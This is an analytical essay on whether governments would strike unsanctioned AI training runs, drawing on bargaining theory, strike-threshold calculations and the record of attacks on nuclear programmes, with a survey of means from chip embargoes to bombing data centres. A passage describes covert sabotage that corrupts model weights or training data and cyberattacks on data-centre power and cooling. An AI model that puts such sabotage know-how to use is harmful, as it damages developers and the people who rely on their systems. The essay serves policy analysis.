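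States may also fight because striking first improves their chance of winning. According to Fearon, no peaceful division is stable if this advantage is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the stake. Powell treats the first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, since a state that waits gives the advantage to its rival. It motivates pre-emptive strikes rather than preventive ones, and Fearon doubts that it often causes wars by itself. An unfinished training run gives its owner no such advantage, though a finished model that could locate a rival's submarines might.

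According to Powell, a state may also attack even without a shift in power, because holding off a threat for ever would cost more than trying to remove it. Suppose a government must spend 0.3 each period on spying and sabotage. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that adds up to 3, so a single attack that cost 2 and ended the threat would be cheaper. But an attack on a data centre probably would not end the threat, because the owner can rebuild.

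A rising state can weaken the commitment problem by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory used to do this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a rival a copy of its weights. This would be more credible than a promise to share the profits of AI, because the developer could not take the copy back. The rival would still need enough chips to use the model, and a second owner would add to the concerns of people who worry about losing control of it.

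### When the rival may not be arming at all

In Fearon's model of preventive war, power shifts by itself, for instance because one economy grows faster, and both sides can see it happening. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in military power. If the other side can see that decision perfectly, it can threaten a preventive war, and the investor backs down. If it cannot, the investor may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapons only once it has them. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example, since the weapons programmes that the Bush administration cited turned out not to exist.

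A training run also results from a decision that other states may or may not detect. Debs and Monteiro's argument therefore partly supports MAIM's advocates, because a visible project can be deterred, and partly supports its critics, because a hidden one may provoke an attack on the wrong target.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model one state working on a nuclear weapon while another tries to follow its progress. Without a deal, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent, then attacks. Both the programme's advances and the observer's discovery of them depend on chance, so sometimes the weapon comes as a surprise, and sometimes the observer attacks a programme that was less advanced than it thought. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits the model's predictions and contradicts earlier studies.

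Once the rival has the weapon, the observer no longer has a reason to attack. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that the observer then concedes just enough to keep the peace. The observer therefore wants to attack as late as possible, but before the rival gets the weapon.

Better spying or sabotage does not always reduce the danger. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, summarises the paper's conclusion that a measure which discourages some states from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage others. In another paper, on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find a similar problem with generous offers. Deals are most likely when a programme has barely begun or is close to success. Late deals have to offer more, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. A developer who thinks other governments will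 offer a lot to stop a nearly finished training run has the same reason to keep training.

### How sure a government would have to be

A government that is considering a strike can start with a simple comparison. Let q be the probability that the training run is really dangerous, and H the harm it would do if it were. A strike costs K whether or not the danger is real, and it averts a share e of the harm. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is qH. If it strikes, it loses K + q(1 − e)H. Striking is better when

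q > K/(e × H)

If K = 0.1H and e = 0.3, the government should strike only if it is more than about 33% sure that the danger is real. An alarm that is right 9% of the time, as in the earlier example, falls far short. Two independent checks that agree would be right 82% of the time, which is enough to justify a strike, but only if K is really as low as 0.1H.

For a strike on a nuclear power, most of K is the risk of war. A value of 0.1H could describe a strike with a one-in-ten chance of starting a war as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent. If that chance were three in ten, the threshold would be 100%, and no amount of evidence would justify the strike. The government could lower the threshold by finding a more effective method. At K = 0.1H, the threshold falls to 17% if a strike averts 60% of the harm, and to 11% if it averts 90%.

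This comparison only shows whether striking is better than doing nothing, and a milder measure may be better than either. Suppose that covert sabotage causes losses of 0.01H and averts 10% of the harm. It is worth trying if q is above 10%. The strike in the example averts an extra 20% of the harm but causes an extra 0.09H in losses, so it is better than sabotage only if q is above 45%. If q is between 33% and 45%, a strike is better than doing nothing but worse than sabotage.

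The threshold for striking also depends on whose costs K includes. A government that counts only its own losses will leave out deaths in the target country and harm to the banks and hospitals that relied on the targeted data centre, so its threshold will be lower than a neutral observer's.

The threshold can also affect the rival's behaviour. In a simple game where the rival can hide a project completely but would not start one if an attack were certain, the chance of a secret project settles at the threshold. If the government thought the chance was higher, it would attack, so the rival would have no reason to start. If the government thought the chance was lower, it would hold back, and the rival would be tempted. At a threshold of 33%, two in three strikes would hit a state with no secret project. More effective strikes would lower the threshold and so make this proportion worse. At 11%,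 the fear of attack would deter most secret projects, but eight in nine strikes would hit an innocent state.

### When better evidence is worth waiting for

Even a government that is sure enough to strike may do better to wait. Suppose it expects conclusive evidence soon, but there is a chance h that by then it will be too late to strike. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gains are

strike now: q × e × H − K

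wait: (1 − h) × q × (e × H − K)

Waiting helps because the government incurs K only if the danger turns out to be real. The results below use the same values as before (K = 0.1H and e = 0.3).

| Chance that the danger is real | Gain from striking now | Gain from waiting, if not too late | Risk of being too late at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04H | 0.04H | None, always wait |
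| 40% | 0.02H | 0.08H | 75% |
| 60% | 0.08H | 0.12H | 33% |
| 80% | 0.14H | 0.16H | 12.5% |

A government that is 40% sure an unsanctioned training run is under way has passed the threshold for striking, but it should still wait for more evidence unless there is at least a 75% chance that waiting would make it too late to strike. If it is 80% sure, it has much less to learn by waiting, so a 12.5% chance of being too late is enough to justify striking now.

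Waiting for more evidence can be worthwhile even if that evidence would be inconclusive. Suppose a further check would catch 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. For a government that is 40% sure that a run is dangerous, waiting for this check is worth 0.066H, and the government should wait unless the risk of being late exceeds about 70%. But sending inspectors is worth nothing if leaders would attack whatever the inspectors found.

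The risk of acting too late depends on how far the run has progressed. Early in a 29-day run, a government can usually watch for another week. Near the end, another week may be too long, because the owner could soon have a finished model and copies of it elsewhere. Governments that find a run late will therefore feel the most pressure to act on weak evidence. Earlier warning could make a strike possible, but it could also prevent one by giving the government time to gather better evidence.

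### How well the theory fits a training run

An attack on a data centre probably only delays its owner, and none of these models accounts for this. In Fearon's model, a war settles the dispute for ever. Suppose the declining state gets half of the benefit in each period and would lose all of it after the shift. With δ = 0.9, preventing the shift permanently is worth 5 to it, delaying it by one period is worth 0.5, and delaying it by five periods is worth about 2. A state that would go to war for a permanent solution may not think a short delay is worth the risk.

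The strategy that Bas and Coe describe also requires a recognisable threshold for success, and AI has no known equivalent of a bomb's worth of uranium. A state that waits until success seems imminent could easily wait too long, or it could decide that success is always imminent.

The theory fits best where states fear domination. Evidence that a run will succeed does nothing to calm a rival with that fear. If states instead fear that the developer will lose control of its model, the commitment problem largely disappears, because the developer would also be a victim and has no wish to exploit the result. The two governments would then disagree about facts rather than about who should have power, and evidence could persuade the developer to stop.

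More information might not prevent a war over domination. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders had been unsure what Hitler wanted and, as they learned more, became less willing to accommodate him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to do so if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Monitoring could likewise make AI rivals less willing to accommodate each other if it confirmed their worst suspicions.

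### Would the United States and China fight over AI?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could lead to war, to defeat by a rival, or to humanity's loss of control over AI. Yet they give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And because both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

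Each of these reasons makes it harder to reach the strike threshold. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will put q close to zero. Doubts about whether an attack would work reduce e, and the danger of nuclear war increases K.

The science fiction argument is probably getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But American policy does not look like that of a government that fears imminent domination. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In their view, China does not clearly behave as though it were racing to superintelligence either. The argument about nuclear weapons seems stronger, because it would still hold if leaders took superintelligence seriously.

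The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading systems are visibly improving themselves in an intelligence explosion. The Cuban case is also partly reassuring, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and left the Soviet Union time to back down.

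They also suggest that war could begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States already disagree about the island's status, and an AI race would increase the chance that a crisis there turned into a war. This seems more plausible than a sudden missile attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. War could start this way without either government deciding to fight over a training run, if one of them became less willing to back down over something else, as Berlin did in 1914.

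Others think the danger is greater. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a range of opinions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the editors' introduction, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

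Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, is more sceptical than many people who use his model. He argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or build a perfect defence against them. An attack on the weapons would be extremely complicated and impossible to test realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, a declining nuclear power could lose wealth and influence but could still protect its survival, so it would have much less reason to attack.

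Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anybody can know this. They suggest that people trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks the truth may not matter much, because a government might attack if it believed a rival was close to such an ability, even if the ability was impossible. This is a serious objection to relying on Fearon's argument, which can restrain leaders only if they believe it.

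Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, responds to the same uncertainty by suggesting that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anybody else can do. Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's proposal also has a problem that follows from Powell's work. A faster race shifts power in less time, and sudden shifts are the kind that states cannot resolve by bargaining.

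The doubts about preventive war matter most for people who want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead and then use its lead to set international safety rules. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan seems to assume China would not attack before the United States succeeded. They mention elsewhere that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That could solve the problem Fearon described, but only after the period when an attack was most tempting.

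An attack on a smaller state without nuclear weapons has a lower K, and e may be higher because the state may have only one or two large data centres. If K is 0.02H and e is 0.6, an attacker needs to be only about 3% sure the danger is real. A powerful government could therefore persuade itself to bomb such a state on evidence it would consider too weak to justify attacking China, even though the smaller state is much less likely to be the first to build a dangerous model.

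## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

A government considering a strike on an unsanctioned training run has to guess how much of the danger the strike would remove. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have raided, bombed and sabotaged since 1942. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied when states attack nuclear programmes and whether the attacks work.

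### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Past conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target and divergent foreign policies each made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, which was nearly three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. The rerun checked the calculation but not whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified the cases correctly.

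Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back, although leaders often gave these fears as reasons for not attacking. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials expected condemnation. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he feared "severe blowback". Perhaps these fears do not stop leaders from considering an attack but do affect their final decision. Too few attacks have taken place to be sure.

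The theory has had one public test. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also thought an attack would do little good. Both countries attacked Iran in 2025, but Israel and Iran had already fired missiles at each other by then, so the reason for thinking an attack unlikely had weakened.

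### Attacks during wars

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The table gives Fuhrmann's accounts of the main wartime cases and one from the uneasy peace after the Gulf War.

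| Attack | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Heavy water plant in occupied Norway | First raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months of production; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| Iran, September 1980 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| Iraq, from 1984 | Bushehr power plant, Iran, under construction | Varying damage over several raids |
| United States and its allies, 1991 | Many sites in Iraq | Heavy damage to some; many bombs missed; unknown sites escaped |
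| United States, January 1993 | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Significant setback to one method of enrichment |

Damage to a plant is a poor measure of an attack's success. Germany was nowhere near a bomb when the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant, so the months of delay probably prevented nothing. In Iraq, inspectors who arrived after the 1991 war found and dismantled much of what six weeks of bombing had missed. Iraq had to let them in because it had lost the war.

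### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Security Council condemned it in Resolution 487. Many politicians have since treated the raid as proof that a single air strike can stop a nuclear programme. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

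Israel knew exactly where Iraq's Osiraq reactor was. It had already tried covert methods, including an explosion in April 1979 that damaged the reactor cores in a French factory, but France delivered the reactor anyway. Nobody knew how much the reactor would have helped Iraq to build a bomb. *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of the plutonium it could have made each year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to make the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

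All of these figures depend on Iraq being able to cheat unnoticed, which Reiter thinks very unlikely. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have cut off the fuel. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and put him to work on a secret programme. It grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the secret programme continued elsewhere.

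Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Osirak raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk they are meant to remove.

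There are good replies to the first part of this argument. According to the Arms Control Association, Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Reiter, himself a critic of the raid, reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. So Saddam intended to build nuclear weapons before the raid, even if Iraq had no organised, well-funded effort to do so until afterwards. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, may also account for some of the programme's growth.

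Defenders of the raid also say that it delayed Iraq's programme. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, holds that losing the reactor set Iraq back several years. In the most careful version of this argument, which Reiter discusses, Jeremy Tamsett says the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli figure. He also points out that by August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and expected to have 1,000 ready by 1993 or 1994. Iraq had not worked out how to design a weapon by 1991, so it probably would not have had a bomb in the Gulf War even without the raid.

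Both sides may be partly right, because a strike can add to the work a programme has left and also make its owner work harder. Suppose the remaining work would take T years at the present effort, the strike adds A years of work, and the owner then multiplies its effort by m. The programme now takes (T + A)/m years, so the strike causes a delay only if

m < 1 + A/T

If a country is ten years from a bomb and a strike adds five years of work, a 50% increase in effort cancels the delay. If the country doubles its effort, it finishes in seven and a half years, sooner than if nobody had attacked. After it was attacked, Iraq multiplied its staff by more than 17. Its output certainly did not grow as fast, because the programme was badly run, but the increase shows how a successful raid could leave the attacker worse off.

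Braut-Hegghammer considers Iraq a unique case and warns against using it to predict the result of an attack elsewhere, according to Carpenter and Grufman's 2011 review for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*.

### Syria, 2007

The next case went much better for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al Kibar, in eastern Syria. The reactor had not started operating. Israeli intelligence had photographs from inside the building. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

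Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and is not known to have built another reactor. It did not retaliate, and few governments complained. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened.

Israel's raid on al Kibar appears to have stopped Syria's nuclear programme permanently, though other factors may have contributed. Syria relied on foreign help and had only one such site, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any programme. The Islamic State group later controlled the area around al Kibar for several years, so the raid may also have prevented it from capturing a reactor, a danger the Israeli planners had not considered.

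### Stuxnet

Supporters of MAIM most often have cyber sabotage in mind, and the best-known example is still Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected the industrial controllers at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly, until some of them broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so they did not know why their machines were failing. Its developers needed to know the make of the controllers and the detailed arrangement of the centrifuges.

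Outside analysts estimate that the Stuxnet worm forced Iran to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials privately claimed that it delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics doubt that the delay was so long, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Iran repaired the damage, tightened its security and put more effort into its own hacking. The worm also spread to computers in many other countries, where security researchers discovered it in 2010 and analysed it.

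Stuxnet probably achieved less than its creators hoped, but it was cheap, killed nobody and did not start a war. It worked for months because the victims mistook the sabotage for bad engineering, which also meant it could not serve as a warning.

### Iran since June 2025

By 2025 Iran had several enrichment plants, experienced engineers and a large stock of enriched uranium, and inspectors knew a lot about them. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from May, describes a 12-day campaign in June 2025 in which Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies thought before the campaign that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year.

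The strikes therefore added roughly six months to Iran's breakout time, but did not necessarily delay a bomb by six months. American intelligence and the IAEA both believe that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, and Iran denies ever having wanted a bomb. If Iran had not decided to build one by June 2025, the extra time would matter only if it later did.

Two months into the larger war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American agencies had not changed their estimate. The Straits Times' sources explained that the attacks had mostly targeted conventional forces, and some analysts added that few nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. According to Adevărul's *Iranul ar avea nevoie de un an pentru a construi o armă*, a Romanian account of the same story, former intelligence analyst Eric Brewer told Reuters that Iran probably still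 had all its nuclear material. He thought it was too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

The most important material is about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iran would still need centrifuges to enrich it further, but it has already done most of the enrichment work.

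Since then, outsiders have been unable to observe much of the programme. The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. In September, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

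The war has not made Iran more willing to compromise either. In July, American analysts thought the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, the same newspaper notes. By November 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power plant, and an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently.

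Some evidence also favours the strikes. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected that Iran could rebuild fairly quickly. Fear of another attack may explain why it has not, though Iran may also be doing nuclear work elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm in September over another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

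An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued that the 2025 strikes had set Iran back, appeared to stabilise the conflict and perhaps warned other states against seeking a bomb. The ceasefire lasted only eight months, which undercuts the claim about stability. The effect on other states is hard to test, because a state that instead concluded it needed a bomb would keep its plans secret.

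The consequences have been far worse than at Osirak. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that shipping was still disrupted and that the fighting was draining American military stocks and political support. The war had other aims too, so the nuclear strikes do not account for all of this. But a government that plans one limited raid cannot assume that the fighting will stop there.

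### Attacks that governments rejected

President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get a bomb, and his officials considered ways to attack its nuclear programme, including sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 an American envoy raised the subject in Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest in acting with the United States. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than Kennedy feared.

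In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the next month. Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the expected military consequences. China did not use its bomb, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. One good outcome cannot prove that the decision was right, but it shows that the fear behind a preventive strike can be exaggerated.

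The United States also considered attacking North Korea's nuclear plants. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities at the plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and General Gary Luck warned that if the Americans tried to "pull an Osirak", the North Koreans "will be coming south".

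The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the deal collapsed over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, but the agreement had stopped plutonium production, without a war, for longer than most estimates of how long the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's programme.

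### How much a small sample can prove

Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and it includes repeated raids on the same plants. Only two of the air raids before 2025 took place in peacetime. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 99% if both count as successes, or from 9% to 91% if Osirak counts as a failure. These 95% ranges assume that every rate was equally likely beforehand. Israel carried out both raids, so the results may also reflect its air force and intelligence services more than the effectiveness of bombing in general.

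Governments are more likely to attack nuclear programmes when they expect to succeed, so past attacks probably make bombing look more effective than it would be against an average programme. The record of covert sabotage is also skewed, because the public hears mainly about operations that were discovered. Nobody can observe how far Iraq would have got if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor.

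### Whether a training run resembles the favourable cases

Early attacks have worked best. Israel hit Iraq's Osirak reactor and the Syrian reactor before either had made any plutonium, whereas Iran already had a stockpile of uranium when it was attacked. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, also distinguishes between attacking a single research reactor and attacking a state that is mastering the whole nuclear fuel cycle. A data centre still under construction resembles Osirak. Once a training run is well advanced and its owner has stored copies of the weights elsewhere, the case is closer to Iran's, though weights are even easier to hide than Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium.

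Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that worked came long before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify in law. An early attack to stop a training run would be even harder to justify, because a half-built data centre looks much the same whether its owner intends to break a treaty or run ordinary commercial services.

The number of sites also matters. Iraq and Syria each had one plant that the rest of the programme depended on. A smaller state with a single large data centre would be in the same position. The United States and China are more like Iran, since they have many large data centres and could continue an interrupted run at another.

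Attackers could probably find a large data centre more easily than the United States found Iraq's hidden nuclear plants in 1991, but they would know much less about what was happening inside it than about its location. Israel had a similar problem with the Osirak reactor. Its location was well known, but experts still disagree about how dangerous it was.

Like Iraq's nuclear programme, many AI projects depend on foreign suppliers, which favours an attacker. After the 1981 raid, France declined to rebuild the reactor. Chip-making countries could likewise refuse to replace the AI chips that a state had lost. This would hurt China less than it would most countries, because Huawei makes AI chips there.

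Skilled people are harder to remove than facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran could rebuild because it had its own experts. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that bombing can't eliminate science but an attacker can destroy know-how. He said killing nuclear specialists could affect Iran's ability to make a working weapon. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and much of what they know has been published or is shared with colleagues at other companies, so in this respect a training run is a worse target than the Iraqi or Syrian programme was.

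The cases differ most in the risk of retaliation. Iraq was busy fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria chose to stay quiet. A small state with no strong allies might do the same after losing a data centre. The risk would be very different with a nuclear power, and Fuhrmann's survey includes no successful attack on the nuclear sites of a state that already had the bomb. The Soviet Union considered such an attack on China in 1969 but held back. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but they missed by a long way.

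## Ways to stop a run and what they would achieve

A government can try to stop an unsanctioned training run in several ways, from mildest to most severe: cutting off the owner's supplies, secret sabotage, open cyberattack, and bombing the data centre. The milder measures are easier to undo and less likely to start a war, but several of them act slowly compared with a run that lasts a month.

| Means | Time to take effect | Deniable? | Reversible? | What the owner keeps |
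|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Months or years | No | Yes | All the chips it already has |
| Ending cloud access | Minutes | No | Yes | Any weights it has downloaded |
| Stopping maintenance | Months | Partly | Yes | Its chips, until they fail |
| Covert sabotage | Days or weeks, after long preparation | Often | Mostly | Chips and older checkpoints |
| Open cyberattack | Minutes or hours, after long preparation | Sometimes | Mostly, after repairs | Chips and checkpoints |
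| Physical attack | Minutes | Rarely | No | Chips and copies at other sites |

### Cutting off chips, cloud access and maintenance

Refusing to sell chips can stop a run only if the developer does not yet have enough of them. A developer that ordered 100,000 H100s for a 29-day run but received only 10,000 would need about 290 days. If the developer already has all the chips, a refusal would not affect the current run but would make the next one harder.

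CNAS (2025) calls a general policy of restricting other countries' access to computing power "compute containment". It prefers to combine an American lead in computing power with diplomacy. A broad embargo gives buyers a reason to develop their own suppliers, as China is doing with Huawei.

If the developer rents its chips, cutting off its cloud access works much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A cloud company could lock out an AI developer just as quickly, and restore access if the accusation proved false. But a developer that has downloaded its latest checkpoint can continue training elsewhere, and a host government that supports the project could seize the data center and keep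 the chips running.

Chip makers could also withhold spare parts, repairs and software updates, but a developer with a few spare chips would hardly notice the loss of failed ones during a single run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, and it attributed about 220 of them to faulty chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 1.3% of its chips in that time, or 9% in a year.

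Embargoes can also lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States and its allies cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders decided to fight before their stocks ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. A state that expected a chip embargo to leave it permanently behind might reason the same way, although it would have more time because chips, unlike oil, are not consumed when used.

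### Covert sabotage and open cyberattack

A saboteur who secretly corrupts a model's weights or training data wants the owner to blame its own engineers. The owner might well do so, since Meta's cluster broke down nearly eight times a day without sabotage. The damage depends mostly on how long the sabotage goes unnoticed. An owner that discovers it after ten days can return to an older checkpoint, but loses those ten days of work and the time it takes to find the cause.

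Repeated sabotage could cause a much longer delay. If the owner lost five days of work in every seven, a 29-day run would take about 100 days. But the saboteurs would have to keep their access throughout, while the owner searched for them. Stuxnet's access lasted for months, but the operators of the centrifuges it damaged had no reason to expect an attack.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that hackers can usually do so much. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work within rules on classified information, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Cyberattacks have therefore rarely had broad and lasting effects. Sulmeyer thinks AI agents may change this. If they do, the state with the best AI would probably gain most, and that is also the state whose training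 runs its rivals most want to stop.

An open cyberattack would more likely target the equipment around the chips. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data centre even if its servers survive. The run stops at once, but the owner can resume from a checkpoint when the equipment works again. If repairs take a week, the run finishes about a week late. An attack on a power station could stop the run for longer, but it would also cut power to homes and hospitals.

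### The attacks of 2026

Armies have long attacked government computer centres. Iran's strikes in March 2026 were among the first deliberate attacks on commercial ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another struck near a third, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The outages affected some banks, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

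Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working in one zone if another fails. Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Egypt Independent reports that Iran attacked an Amazon site there again in July and that the United States responded to the Iranian attacks by hitting a data centre in Iran. By then the two countries had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf.

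On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work to other regions, often using backups. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still trying to restore the other two zones in the Emirates. It promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

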